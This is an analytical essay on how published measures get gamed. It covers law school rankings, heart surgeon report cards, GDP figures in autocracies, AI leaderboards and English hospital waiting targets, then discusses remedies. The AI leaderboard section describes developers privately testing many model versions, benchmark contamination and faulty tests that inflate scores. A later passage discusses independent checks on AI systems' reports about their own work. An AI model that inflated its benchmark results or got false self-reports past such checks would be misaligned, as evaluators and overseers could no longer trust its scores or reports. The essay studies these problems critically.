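In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco go further than any of these results. They argue that the decay of measures is "structural rather than accidental", and that all metrics decay under enough pressure to optimise them. They think AI makes the problem worse because developers can train a model directly on what an evaluation rewards, without anyone having to study the test and plan a response.

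Their essay gives examples but no theorem, and the examples do not establish that decay is inevitable. Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran during them. This was deliberate cheating, so it cannot show that measures fail without malice. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. That case involved no malice, but developers can at least partly deal with such accidents by writing new questions and keeping them private.

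The word "enough" also makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a measure has stayed accurate, one can say that the pressure on it was too weak. The claim would be more useful if it predicted how much pressure a given measure could withstand before becoming inaccurate. Theory also doesn't require every measure to decay, as equal gaming ability and Lovén and Tarkoma's cutoff both show.

Gasser and colleagues accept that some gains on AI tests reflected real ability, and they do not say that measurement is useless. Their claim is more convincing if "structural" means that the incentive to game comes with the situation and returns each time the measure is fixed, as it would for Hanoi's rat catchers. Whether people then find a new way to raise the measure, and how misleading it becomes, depends on how much effort or money gaming takes and on how people differ, so both have to be established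 case by case.

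## What happened when measures were published and acted on

Economists, sociologists and auditors have studied how much of the change in a few published measures came from false reporting, effort moved from other work, and real improvement. The mix differs greatly between law school rankings, death rates among surgeons' patients, growth figures, AI leaderboards and hospital waiting times, and nobody has measured the shares exactly for any of them.

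### American law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. For much of that time, reputation surveys made up 40 per cent of a school's score, selectivity in admissions 25 per cent, graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam 20 per cent, and resources such as spending per student 15 per cent.

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) used these rankings to study how people change their behaviour because they are being measured, drawing mainly on interviews inside law schools. It describes two mechanisms, the first of which is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school drops a few places by chance, some strong applicants go elsewhere, so the next class has lower test scores and the school now deserves its lower place. The surveys add to this, because a professor who knows little about a distant school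 may rely on its rank from last year. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 confirm that rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted.

The other mechanism is *commensuration*, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. A school that trains public defenders and one that trains corporate lawyers get scores on the same scale, and qualities outside the formula earn no credit. Commensuration also makes small differences look important. If 50 schools have scores spread evenly between 40 and 60, neighboring schools are about 0.4 points apart. A school that loses 10 points on selectivity because it admits students with weaker test scores loses 2.5 points overall and falls about six places.

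Schools' responses ranged from ordinary management to fraud. Many moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the surveys. Some admitted weaker students as second-year transfers, because the formula counted only the scores of first-year entrants. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. A few lied about their data. In 2011, Villanova and the University of Illinois admitted that their law schools had reported false grades or test scores for new students, and the American Bar Association later fined Illinois $250,000.

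According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, Sauder and Espeland interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members and concluded that most law schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank. The scope of that finding depends on what counts as manipulation. A careers office that phones every graduate may be trying to raise the employment figure, but it may also find some of them jobs. Interviews are good evidence that such tactics exist and that people feel pressed to use them, but they can't show how many places in the rankings a school gained by each tactic, or whether students learned less law as a result.

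In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard said they would stop sending data to the magazine, and dozens of others followed. Yale complained that the formula penalised schools for helping graduates into public-interest work and for giving need-based aid. The magazine kept ranking the schools that had left, using figures that the American Bar Association requires them to publish. For its 2023 edition, it dropped spending per student from the formula, cut the weight of the reputation surveys to 25 per cent and raised the weight of employment after graduation to 33 per cent.

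Applicants could still read the table even if the schools refused to cooperate. The new formula also gives full credit for some jobs that the school itself funds. This addresses part of Yale's complaint, but it lets a rich school raise its employment figure by hiring its own graduates.

### Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that a database does not record.

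Surgeons can improve a published death rate without saving anyone by turning away frail patients whose extra risk the database does not record. Suppose 100 sturdy patients each have a 2 per cent chance of dying after surgery and 100 frail ones each have a 12 per cent chance. If surgeons operate on all of them, 14 die and the death rate is 7 per cent. If they turn away half of the frail patients, 8 of the remaining 150 die and the rate falls to 5.3 per cent. But if the 50 they turn away each have a 20 per cent chance of dying without surgery, 10 of them die, and total deaths rise from 14 to 18.

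Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme. They compared changes between 1987 and 1994 in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They followed all patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack and all patients who had a bypass. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on, but the report cards should not have changed who was in the heart attack group, because a heart attack is an emergency and most patients go to the nearest hospital. The researchers used the cost of patients' hospital care in the year before admission as a rough measure of how ill they were.

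| Patients | Outcome | Estimated effect of the report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Hospital spending in the year before | 3.9 to 5.3 per cent lower |
| Bypass | Death within a year | 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Heart attack | Bypass within a year | 0.6 to 0.9 points higher |
| Heart attack | Readmission with heart failure within a year | 0.5 points higher |
| Heart attack | Death within a year | 0.45 points higher, but only weakly established |
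| Heart attack | Hospital spending in the year after | About 4 per cent higher |

Fewer bypass patients died (second row), which would please a reader of the report cards, but much of the fall came from surgeons operating on healthier people (first row). Heart attack patients as a group did no better. All the additional bypasses went to those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than among the healthier patients, against an average rate of around 9 per cent. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, and everyone was treated later.

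Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The report cards had some of the benefits their supporters expected. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and the sicker ones went to teaching hospitals more often, which suggests that the information helped match patients with suitable doctors. But the researchers concluded that, on balance, the programmes made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

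That conclusion rests on two states and at most four years of data. The researchers also measured illness crudely, by hospital spending in the year before, which was zero for about seven in ten heart attack patients. When they used only neighbouring states for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, though the harm to sicker patients remained. They also warned that over a longer period surgeons might improve, or the worst might stop performing the operation.

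Dranove and colleagues argued that earlier studies of New York, which had credited the report cards with large improvements in care, mistook a change in which patients had surgery for a change in quality. They found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at bypass patients. Doctors may also have changed how they recorded illness. Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the proportion of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled after the programme began. Recording more illness lowers a surgeon's adjusted death rate. The increase may have been partly exaggeration and partly doctors recording illness they had previously left out.

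Later research found more improvement. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum's *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004) found that New York hospitals flagged for high death rates lost patients and afterwards did better on risk-adjusted mortality. Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) estimated that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning from report cards how they compared with their colleagues as they did to the prospect of more patients and profit. These surgeons resemble the teacher who values learning for its own sake, except that they also learned something new from the published measure.

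Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues and a later one by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that public report cards lead to both patient selection and better quality. This overstates the 2003 study's support for better quality, because that study attributed the lower death rate to selection. Still, a hospital can select patients and improve its care at the same time. The 2003 results are strong evidence that the published death rate exaggerated the early gains, but much weaker evidence that publication did harm in the long run.

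### Growth figures and night-time lights

Voters, investors and lenders judge governments by growth figures that the governments compile themselves. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checks those figures against satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Richer economies usually give off more light, and a finance ministry would struggle to fake light across a whole country. The comparison covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper.

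The method uses the usual relation between light and reported GDP in democracies as a baseline. Under authoritarian governments, the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP. Where a democracy would report growth of 2 per cent, a fully authoritarian government would report about 2.7 per cent, an overstatement of roughly 35 per cent. Compounded over 21 years, annual growth of 2 per cent makes an economy 52 per cent larger, while 2.7 per cent makes it 75 per cent larger.

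Autocracies might differ from democracies in many ways that affect lighting, so evidence about when and where the gap widens is more persuasive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), reports that the gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country has become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. A government that still hopes for such aid has a reason not to look rich. In a Harris School of Public Policy interview, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. It does not appear in international trade, where the other country's records would expose it. Deliberate exaggeration would produce this pattern, which is not obviously explained by differences in street lighting.

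The estimate still assumes that, without manipulation, the relation between light and GDP would not vary with how democratic a country is, after accounting for other differences such as economic structure, electrification and the quality of the statistical office. This assumption is explicit in the earlier version. Several later papers give reasons to be careful about it, though most study night-time lights in general and do not test his result.

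Bluhm and McCord found that lights respond to growth differently from place to place, and less where GDP is already high. Taken alone, this probably works against Martinez's result, because a given rise in light should then go with more GDP growth in rich countries, and many democracies are rich. But other differences could push the estimate up. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that the estimated relation between light and economic activity also depends on the size of the areas compared and on how unevenly activity is spread within them. It warns against applying the relation without further calibration in poor, agricultural, informal or weakly lit economies, and several autocracies fit that description.

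The satellites are another source of error. Martinez used an older series, DMSP, which blurs light across neighbouring areas. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, estimated the economic damage from typhoons in the Philippines and found effects more than 50 per cent larger with DMSP than with a newer series. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, found a similar discrepancy when they related lights to children's weight. Both comparisons concern small areas, and blurring should matter less for whole countries, where most of the misplaced light stays within the same border. Even so, the 35 per cent is a rough estimate.

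Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also used lights, and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez's figure implies 0.7 points for a country that truly grows by 2 per cent. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but they rely on the same kind of evidence, so any fault in it would affect both. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), by contrast, found no association between data manipulation and political rights, press freedom or the independence of the statistical office, though it did find less manipulation in countries more open to the world economy. The first result is hard to reconcile with the view that democratic checks keep figures honest, and the disagreement is unresolved.

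If Martinez is right, the gap is almost entirely false reporting, because it consists of growth that appears in the accounts without the light that would normally go with it. Moving money from schools into factories to raise the growth rate would have raised output, and the lights should have become brighter.

### AI leaderboards and tests

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess federations rate players. Developers advertise high rankings, and customers and journalists notice them.

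In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests and found that the site let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This gives the developer an advantage even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest rating is probably one that random error has raised. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 equal versions will be about 20 points too high on average. To check that such differences arise by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

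They also found that a few large companies had received much more of the site's data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received about 30 per cent combined. In an experiment, they trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena-style requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its score on a general-knowledge test did not improve. The model had become better at the kind of request Arena users send, which helps those users but does not show greater ability overall.

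LMArena rejected much of this, replying that it had announced its policy on testing unreleased models a year earlier, that any developer could use it, and that choosing the version people like best is a sensible way to build a product. It also disputed several of the paper's figures. The reply is partly fair. If the site keeps collecting votes for the version a developer releases, the effect of lucky private test results on its rating should fade. And if the versions really differ, the developer has picked one that voters prefer. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the goal is to please voters or to find the most capable model.

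In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 on LMArena, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version released to the public. When LMArena later rated the released version, it ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not met its expectations of developers, and changed its rules. No vote was false, but readers who assumed the rating described the model they could download were wrong.

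SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems taken from public software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs tests to check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by paying software developers to weed out bad problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and said that scores on it no longer measured coding ability well.

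The audit found two faults. First, leading models had seen some of the problems or their solutions during training. Because the projects are public, this can happen when a developer collects code from the internet without thinking of the test. Such *contamination* raises scores just as cheating does, but the developer may not know it has occurred. Second, some tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found this fault in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. That share does not apply to the whole set, because the sample was chosen for difficulty, but those 82 problems alone make up 16 per cent of the set.

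A faulty test can reward contamination, even though it lowers scores and so is not gaming in the usual sense. If the test accepts only one way of writing a correct solution, a model that remembers the original solution will pass, while one that works out an equally good answer will fail. High scores then partly reflect memory, even if no one meant them to.

The two disputes provide evidence of private testing and selective publication, which were deliberate but allowed by the site. They also provide evidence of contamination and bad tests, both of which could arise by accident, but no evidence that developers falsified results. Neither study establishes how much of the overall rise in scores was real. Models did become much better at programming in these years, and a test with such flaws could still have tracked much of that progress before it stopped distinguishing the best models from one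 another.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the English National Health Service set hospitals targets for waiting times and published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust. Managers of trusts with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe this regime, known as "targets and terror", in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent two years later.

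Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Emergency departments had been assessed on a single week in March 2003, and some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for it. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because waiting time was measured only from when patients came through the door. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and in some areas many recorded times were just under eight minutes and very few were just over. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to meet the target.

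Gaming sometimes harmed people as well as distorting the figures. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Like the teacher with two tasks, the hospital shifted effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Bevan and Hood cite evidence that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

To test whether the targets did more than this, Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service and was also raising its health spending, but did not publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), they estimated that the English policy cut the proportion of people waiting more than six months for planned treatment by between 6 and 9 percentage points. In a later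 paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they looked for signs that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely watched care, and found none.

The comparison with Scotland makes it unlikely that waits in England fell only because all of Britain was spending more on health. But other changes that happened at the time in England and not in Scotland could account for some of the difference, and neglect that nobody recorded would not appear in hospital records.

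Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) tested the four-hour emergency target against patient deaths, which are much harder to falsify than waiting times. It relies on the unusually large number of patients who left emergency departments just before four hours. Suppose the smooth pattern at shorter and longer waits suggests that about 200 patients would leave in the last ten minutes before the deadline if there were no target, but 500 actually do. The other 300 are patients whom staff hurried to meet the target. The researchers estimated how much sooner these patients left, and compared deaths among patients near the deadline with what the same smooth pattern would predict.

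The target shortened waits by an estimated 19 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced deaths among them by an estimated 14 per cent. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to hospital. Admitting a patient ends the measured wait, so doctors may have admitted some people only to meet the target. Based on which patients and hospitals benefited most, the researchers thought the shorter waits were more likely than the admissions to have saved lives.

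The result depends on how accurately the study estimated what would have happened without the target, because nobody can observe which individual patients staff hurried. The data also come from around 2011 to 2013, a decade after the worst stories of gaming, so they do not show that the early regime saved lives. Even so, the result suggests that similar-looking clusters just under a target can have different causes. When ambulance times clustered just under eight minutes, inspectors found altered records. Emergency patients' times clustered in much the same way just under four hours, but many of those patients seem to have been people whom staff really did treat sooner.

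### Where measures held up

The stakes were high both for the measures that failed and for the one that did best. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over the waiting-time target, and their hospitals both gamed it and cut waits. Other differences between the measures fit the outcomes better.

| Measure | Could those measured choose what counted? | Did one's gain mean another's loss? | Outside check on the result |
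|---|---|---|---|
| Law school rankings | Partly, through transfers and part-time students | Yes | Few before the use of public data |
| Surgical death rates | Yes, by declining patients | Partly | Records of all heart attack patients |
| Growth figures | Yes, in items only the government records | No | Night-time lights, trade partners' records |
| AI leaderboards | Yes, by choosing which version to publish | Yes | New tests and further votes |
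| Emergency waits | Much less, though they could delay the start of the clock | No | Death records |

An emergency department has to treat nearly everyone who comes in, whereas a surgeon can turn a patient away and a developer can leave 26 versions unpublished. The wait was also close to what patients cared about, because they benefit from a shorter wait even if nothing else improves. A law school's rank is further from what a student wants to learn, and a school can climb only by pushing another down. English hospitals also seem to have had practical ways of treating people sooner. The premise that gaming is easier than improving therefore looks true of a surgeon's choice of patients but false of at least some emergency departments.

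The successful waiting-time regime also harmed some patients, including eye patients in Bristol. Measuring waiting times and measuring bypass deaths both led to some improvement and some gaming, mainly in different proportions.

These cases also can't show how common gaming is. Four of them are well known because somebody suspected a problem, and the fifth is here because it seemed to be an exception. Few researchers study measures that work well, and none can study gaming that nobody detects. Systematic audits are a better guide. In 2003 the Audit Commission, which then checked public bodies in England, examined waiting-list records at 41 hospital trusts and found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry by the National Audit Office had found that nine trusts improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. Three in 41 is far lower than the "most"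 reported for law schools, but the auditors were counting false records, while Sauder and Espeland were counting every kind of strategy. A hospital that delayed its follow-up appointments could have kept accurate records and passed the audit.

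## Ways to make a public measure harder to game

The structural argument depends on all five of its premises, so a remedy needs to make only one of them false. It can keep people from learning what raises their score, stop them from altering the data, remove the gain from altering it, or make less depend on the result. In practice, most remedies only weaken a premise, and some that suit a bonus scheme do not suit a measure the public reads.

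### Secrecy and chance

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that the content of civil service examinations should be unpredictable, because a pupil who does not know which questions will come up has to study the whole syllabus. In 2004 Bevan and Hood suggested assessing English hospitals with more randomness, "at the expense of transparency". Both changes would make it harder for people to learn what affects their score. Ederer, Holden and Meyer cite these proposals in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018) and work out when such opacity is worthwhile.

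In one model, an agent does two tasks for an employer who wants effort on both. Some agents find the first task easier and others the second, but only the agent knows which. An agent who knows how much each task pays puts too much effort into the easier one. Letting agents choose from a menu of published pay rates does not get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. The employer can instead write two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and commit to choosing between them by a coin toss. The agent learns the result only after doing the work.

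Suppose a teacher has 12 units of effort a week. An hour on reading takes 1 unit and an hour on arithmetic takes 1.5. If the city pays the same for an hour of either, she spends 12 hours on reading and none on arithmetic. If it tosses a coin at the end of the year and pays for only one subject, neglecting arithmetic gives her an even chance of earning nothing. Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of pay. If hers does, she will spend 6 hours on reading and 4 on arithmetic. A teacher who did not mind risk would still spend all 12 hours on reading, because only her average pay would matter.

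The teacher's pay now depends partly on luck, so the city has to pay her more on average to make the job worth taking. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme beats the coin toss if the employer already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. They also prove that the coin toss beats every published scheme of this simple kind in certain extreme cases, such as when the agent finds one task only slightly easier than the other, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure results precisely.

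A coin toss between two formulas still works if the teacher knows both formulas and the odds. Secrecy is less reliable because, as Manheim points out, people infer a hidden rule from the rewards they see, and officials who know the rule may help them cheat, especially if the officials are judged by the same results. In the simulated hiring test described earlier, people who took a language model's advice raised their scores without seeing the rule. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when the regulator uses each one once and then changes it, as examiners do with questions.

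Neither method stops a trick that helps under every formula. In 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details" of its rankings. But a law school that reports inflated test scores for its new students still benefits as long as the formula gives those scores any positive weight.

Both methods also make it harder to treat people fairly. Two teachers who do the same work may get different pay, and a school that loses its bonus under a secret rule cannot check or contest the decision. Manheim thinks public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms do. He suggests a compromise: the regulator publishes a full list of possible measures, and an independent third party decides afterwards which to count. The third party can drop a measure that people have obviously gamed, which discourages gaming. However, people then wait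 longer to find out how they did, and the third party could use its discretion to favour some of them.

### Several independent checks

Checking a claim in several ways makes it harder for those being measured to influence the data, because someone who can alter one record may be unable to alter three. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a paper on AI systems that report on their own work, uses the rule that, if the checks are independent, the share of false claims that escape them all is the product of the shares that each one misses. Three independent checks that each catch half of false claims let through 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If all three catch exactly the same claims, they let through 50 per cent, the same as one check would.

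Real checks usually fall in between. Suppose a fifth of false claims are undetectable by any check, and each check independently catches 62.5 per cent of the rest. Each check still catches half of all false claims.

| Relation between the checks | Escape one check | Escape three checks | Escape ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Shared blind spot of one fifth | 50% | 24% | 20% |
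| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Auditors would have such a blind spot if they all relied on a hospital's own records, which omit patients the hospital kept waiting in ambulances. Checks can fail this way even when nobody is cheating. In an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recall that the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

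The proportion of claimed successes that are false depends on how many people lie as well as on the checks' miss rates, so Su is wrong to treat the product of the miss rates as an upper limit on it. If 100 people make true claims and 900 make false ones, three independent checks that together miss about one in eight false claims let through about 112 of them, which is more than half of all the claims that pass.

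Checks therefore need to deter false claims as well as catch them. Suppose a false claim brings a gain of 1 if it goes undetected. With one check that catches half of all false claims, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed 1 to make lying unprofitable on average. With three such independent checks, a penalty above about 0.14 is enough.

Su adds that predictable audits are no better than none. Some English emergency departments, for example, brought in extra staff for the single week in which they were assessed. Random audits are also easier to defend than random rewards, because an honest hospital loses only the time the audit takes.

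Adding measures of other things can help too. Manheim notes that when a city tests only reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of time spent on art makes schools less likely to drop art. But testing more subjects takes up more lesson time, and it does not help if pupils cheat on all the tests in the same way. Someone also has to work out how schools might game each new measure.

Combining the measures into one score makes that harder for both schools and officials. It can also rank a school below one that does worse with every group of pupils. Suppose 20% of school A's pupils come from richer families, compared with 80% of school B's. A's richer pupils average 80 and its poorer ones 60, while B's average 75 and 55. A does better with both groups, but its overall average is 64 and B's is 71. A school judged on the overall average could gain more by recruiting richer pupils than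 by teaching better. Publishing the two groups' results separately would remove that advantage.

### Finding out who games most

Regulators can rarely audit everyone. The American government pays private health insurers more for sicker patients, using diagnoses that the insurers report. Some insurers report extra diagnoses, which is known as upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, and proposes a way to choose which insurers to audit.

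An insurer's reported rate of illness is a poor guide to how much it exaggerates. In one example, insurer A has healthy customers, of whom 5 per cent have a certain illness, but it reports 10 per cent. Insurer B has sicker customers, of whom 12 per cent have the illness, and it reports about 14 per cent. An auditor who goes by the reported rates will investigate B, although A has added 5 percentage points and B less than 2.

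A high rate may simply mean that an insurer's customers are sicker, so an auditor cannot tell from the reports alone how much either insurer has added. But the auditor can estimate what A would have reported about customers like B's, which in this example is 17 per cent, compared with the 14 that B reported. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such comparisons correctly rank agents by how willing they are to game, though they do not measure how much each one games.

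In a simulation with 20 agents whose cases differed widely, the best version of the method caught about 86 per cent of the five worst offenders with seven audits. A program that looks for unusual records caught 52 per cent, and choosing at random would catch 35 per cent. When all the agents had similar cases, the new method had no clear advantage over the program.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how readily their doctors seemed to diagnose diabetes in Medicare patients, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are for-profit. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. With 104 comparisons, about five would look statistically significant by chance.

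The method treats every difference between agents with similar cases as gaming, but a doctor who tests more people for diabetes will also find more of it. The method also relies on the rest of the record being accurate. In the Medicare study, that record included the previous year's diagnoses, which providers had the same reason to inflate. Inflating them would make later gaming harder to detect. Chang and colleagues warn that powerful organisations could use such rankings to accuse people who cannot easily defend themselves. They recommend running the method alongside existing audits for a while before anyone acts on its results.

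### Rules that make honesty the best answer

A regulator can also choose a rule under which people gain nothing by lying, and publish it. People game a measure when that is an easier way to a better result than behaving honestly, and such a rule aims to remove that advantage. Unlike secrecy, this approach works best when everyone understands the rule.

Setting the thermostat to the median was one such rule. The same reasoning applies if a library asks five people how many evening hours it should open each week, and their true preferences are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The person who wants 10 can raise the mean from 6 to 10 by reporting 30, but the median stays at 6.

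Michelson prefers such surveys to correcting biased answers afterwards. He follows a suggestion by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that researchers design studies so that it is in people's interest to reveal their true preferences. Michelson acknowledges that this approach assumes people know the formula and can work out how their answers affect the result. He recommends it only where measurement distorts the data but doesn't change the people themselves.

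The median protects against lying only if people always prefer a result closer to their own figure. Suppose the five numbers are budgets for a swimming pool, in millions. The person who wants to spend 10 might prefer a small pool for 4 to a large, half-finished one for 6. She can then lower the median to 4 by reporting 0. The median also fails if one person can answer several times. If the person who wants 10 evening hours adds two false responses of 10, the median rises from 6 to 8.

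Sometimes the median is also the wrong number to know. For the figures 2, 4, 6, 8 and 100, the median is 6 and the mean is 24. A company that wants to predict its customers' total demand needs the mean.

League tables pose a more basic problem, because a school wants the highest score it can get rather than one close to what its pupils really know. If schools rated themselves and always preferred a higher rating, they would all report the maximum, and taking the median would not help. The approach therefore suits surveys of preferences better than rankings of performance.

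### Design, review and replacement

Much of Manheim's advice is about what to do before choosing a measure. The people in charge should first agree on the goal. If some members of a school board want well-informed citizens and others want employable graduates, they may need to compromise before any measure can serve both groups. They should then work out what causes the result they want, whom the measure will affect and which data could show success.

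Manheim suggests that regulators *pre-game* a measure before adopting it, by imagining how people would game it. An official in Hanoi who asked how someone could get a rat's tail without reducing the number of rats might have thought of releasing rats alive, breeding them or smuggling them in. Pre-gaming takes little effort and helps the regulator find and block the easiest tricks, but it can also produce too many rules. For example, a city that pays teachers for classroom hours discourages them from planning lessons. If it responds by requiring fixed hours of planning, teachers lose the freedom to decide what their pupils need.

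Other advice aims to lower the stakes so that people have less reason to act on the measure. Frankel and Kartik found that a regulator can help by committing to give a score less weight than the data justify. The regulator can also reward reaching a fixed standard instead of paying for every extra point. This removes the reason to push a score ever higher, but people just short of the standard may still cheat, and those above it may stop trying. A limit can also become a target. Manheim reports that after regulators capped airline crews' duty hours and required airlines to record them, airlines tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before.

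Keeping the stakes low can also be hard. Britain introduced a phonics check to find young children at risk of reading difficulties, but according to Manheim, it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

Manheim advises setting a review date when a measure is adopted. Gasser and colleagues, who write about the oversight of AI, want every major evaluation framework to expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. They also call for regular independent reviews and for several evaluators with different incentives. Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top scores that bunch together, or scores that rise while real-world results do not.

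An expiry date gives people less time to learn how to raise a score. If schools need two years to learn how to drill pupils for a test, a new test every year gives them little chance to exploit it, while a new test every five years allows about three years of distorted results. Replacing a measure can also limit selection. In the earlier example, the cautious pundits would have about 55 per cent of the audience after two years, compared with 72 per cent after ten. This helps only if the next rating does not favour caution as well. Frequent changes also make it harder for the city to tell whether pupils are learning more than they did five years ago. The warning signs can mislead too, since top scores also bunch together when everyone has really improved.

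Gasser and colleagues also oppose combining everything into one score, because a system can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. For hiring software, they recommend separate measures of how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicant. A trick that raises one measure may lower another, which makes gaming harder. But they recognise that regulators and the public want simple judgements, and a newspaper could still average the three figures and publish a ranking.

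Neither Manheim nor Gasser and colleagues tested whether organisations that follow the advice suffer less gaming. They support their advice with arguments and examples, and Manheim says his guidelines will not make measures impossible to exploit.

### Whether the relationship needs changing instead

Dan Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that worry about a gamed metric is often a sign of bad management. He follows the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who thought a manager should settle what a unit will produce and what resources it may use, then let the unit decide how to do the work. Davies argues that nobody can game output and resources because they are not proxies for anything. Problems start when a manager uses indirect measures to control how the work is done. Staff who subvert those measures may be working around damage the manager is causing.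 On this view, the best remedy is to stop acting on such measures, so that staff have no reason to game them.

One reader replied that people can measure almost nothing directly. Even a count of smallpox cases would fall if a health ministry tested fewer people. Davies says that people who complain about "teaching to the test" should complain instead that the test measures the wrong thing. Another reader pointed out that no test can fully measure what education is supposed to achieve. If so, a city cannot simply specify the output it wants from its schools and leave the rest to them.

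Davies concedes that few managers can hand a problem to a unit they trust completely. He recommends that the rest use several overlapping measures, retire and update them regularly, and respond to a bad reading with a thorough investigation instead of an automatic penalty. A school with a misleadingly low score would then be inspected rather than closed. It would still have some reason to game the score if inspections were unpleasant or could lead to closure.

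The evidence is mixed on whether trusting public servants works better than holding them to measures. Manheim cites research by Rasul and colleagues that found that giving civil servants autonomy worked better than relying on extensive measurement and accountability. But the comparison between England and Scotland suggests that threatening hospital managers' jobs helped shorten waits.

Davies's advice is easiest to follow when the person using the measure also manages the people it describes. A city can negotiate with its head teachers over results and resources, but parents who use a league table to choose a school cannot. Without the table, many would have to rely on reputation or on what other parents told them.
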